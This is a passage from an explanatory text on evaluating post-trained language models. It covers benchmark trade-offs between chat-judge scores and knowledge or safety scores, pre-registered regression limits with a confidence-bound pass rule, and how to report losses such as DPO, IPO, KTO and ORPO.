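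Open post-training reports already include many such scores. Ettinger and colleagues list 20 scores, including AlpacaEval, for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct after each stage.

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
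| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 27.5 points, while the safety score fell by 3.2. An evaluator who looked only at AlpacaEval would have rejected the last training stage, which added almost 35 points on AIME.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), another open report, separates the benchmarks that guided development from held-out ones that the developers never used to choose checkpoints. It also tracks answer length. In the 70-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning shortened answers on three chat benchmarks from an average of 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then lengthened them to 495.

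Papers on new losses can be much narrower. Sun, for example, used length-controlled AlpacaEval as the primary measure in 2026.

### Setting a regression limit in advance

The evaluator should decide before the final test how large a drop ε is acceptable on each benchmark, because a table of 20 scores will nearly always contain some drops, and it is easy to call them small after seeing them. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show why finding no significant drop isn't enough. Small, noisy tests rarely find significant drops, so a careless evaluation makes a harmful model more likely to pass.

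The safer rule puts the burden of proof on the new model. Let $\hat D$ be its score minus the old model's on the same questions. The new model passes only if

$$\hat D-1.645\,\text{SE}\ \ge\ -\varepsilon$$

It is safer to pass a model only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its change in score stays within the allowed drop. Suppose the true drop is 20 points, the limit is 5 and the standard error is 10. A lenient rule that rejects only models with a drop significantly beyond the limit would pass this one 56% of the time, but the safer rule would pass it less than 0.1% of the time. In a simulation with 32 groups of test questions, one of which had a drop just beyond the limit, the lenient rule passed the harmful model in 99.7% of trials and the safer rule passed it in 2.6%.

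The limit has to suit the size of the test. If two models differ in correctness on 10% of questions, the standard error on 540 questions, about the size of IFEval, is 1.4 points. With a limit of 2 points, a new model with the same score as the old one would fail. The test would need about 1,550 questions to give the new model an 80% chance of passing when the two are truly equal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with images of digits, the safer rule rejected every new model because there was too little data.

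*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) justifies its 3-point limit on losses by comparing it with a larger gain that matters in practice. Moving from a 3-billion- to a 7-billion-parameter model added at least 5.2 points. The paper also checks that its verdicts stay the same for any limit between 2.6 and 3.1 points, but that range is rather narrow.

A workable procedure is:

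1. Choose the benchmarks, the limits and the comparison model, and write them down with a commitment to publish the result either way. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) did this with a limit of 5 points and reported one model that passed and one that failed.
2. Select the settings and checkpoint on separate development questions.
3. Test the selected model and the comparison model on the same questions, and keep the result for each question.
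4. Accept the new model only if it passes on every benchmark.

The threshold needs no correction for the number of benchmarks, because a harmful model must still pass the benchmark on which it is worse, but it does need a correction if the final test is run on several checkpoints. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials without the correction and in 3.0% with it.

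### Reporting a method that wins on chat and loses elsewhere

An average over all benchmarks hides conflicts between chat scores and scores on checkable benchmarks. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that AlpacaEval scores changed about ten times as much as scores on its other benchmarks. If a method gains 20 points on AlpacaEval and loses 2 on each of four other tests, its average still rises by 2.4 points. The two kinds of score therefore belong in separate columns, especially because Mahadik and colleagues found that they can favour different training settings.

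Feuer and colleagues' comparison of losses on the UltraChat model shows what such a table can reveal.

| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |

(Two entries conflict with the earlier results for the same models, which give the SFT model 9.2 on Arena-Hard and the DPO model 48.5 on safety.)

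IPO has the highest score from the judge. It raised the Arena-Hard score by 11 points but lowered the knowledge score by about 2, so calling it the best method would be misleading. ORPO kept the model's knowledge but lowered the safety score by almost 5 points. If a method could lose at most 1 point on any test, all four would fail, even before allowing for sampling error.

The paper should also state which uses the result supports. A 2-point drop in knowledge may be acceptable in a model for creative writing, but not in one that answers medical questions. The new loss function may also differ from the baseline only in having trained the model harder, since more training with any loss function can raise the judge's score and lower other scores. Plotting knowledge against win rate for several checkpoints of each method would show whether the new loss function preserves more knowledge at the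 same win rate.
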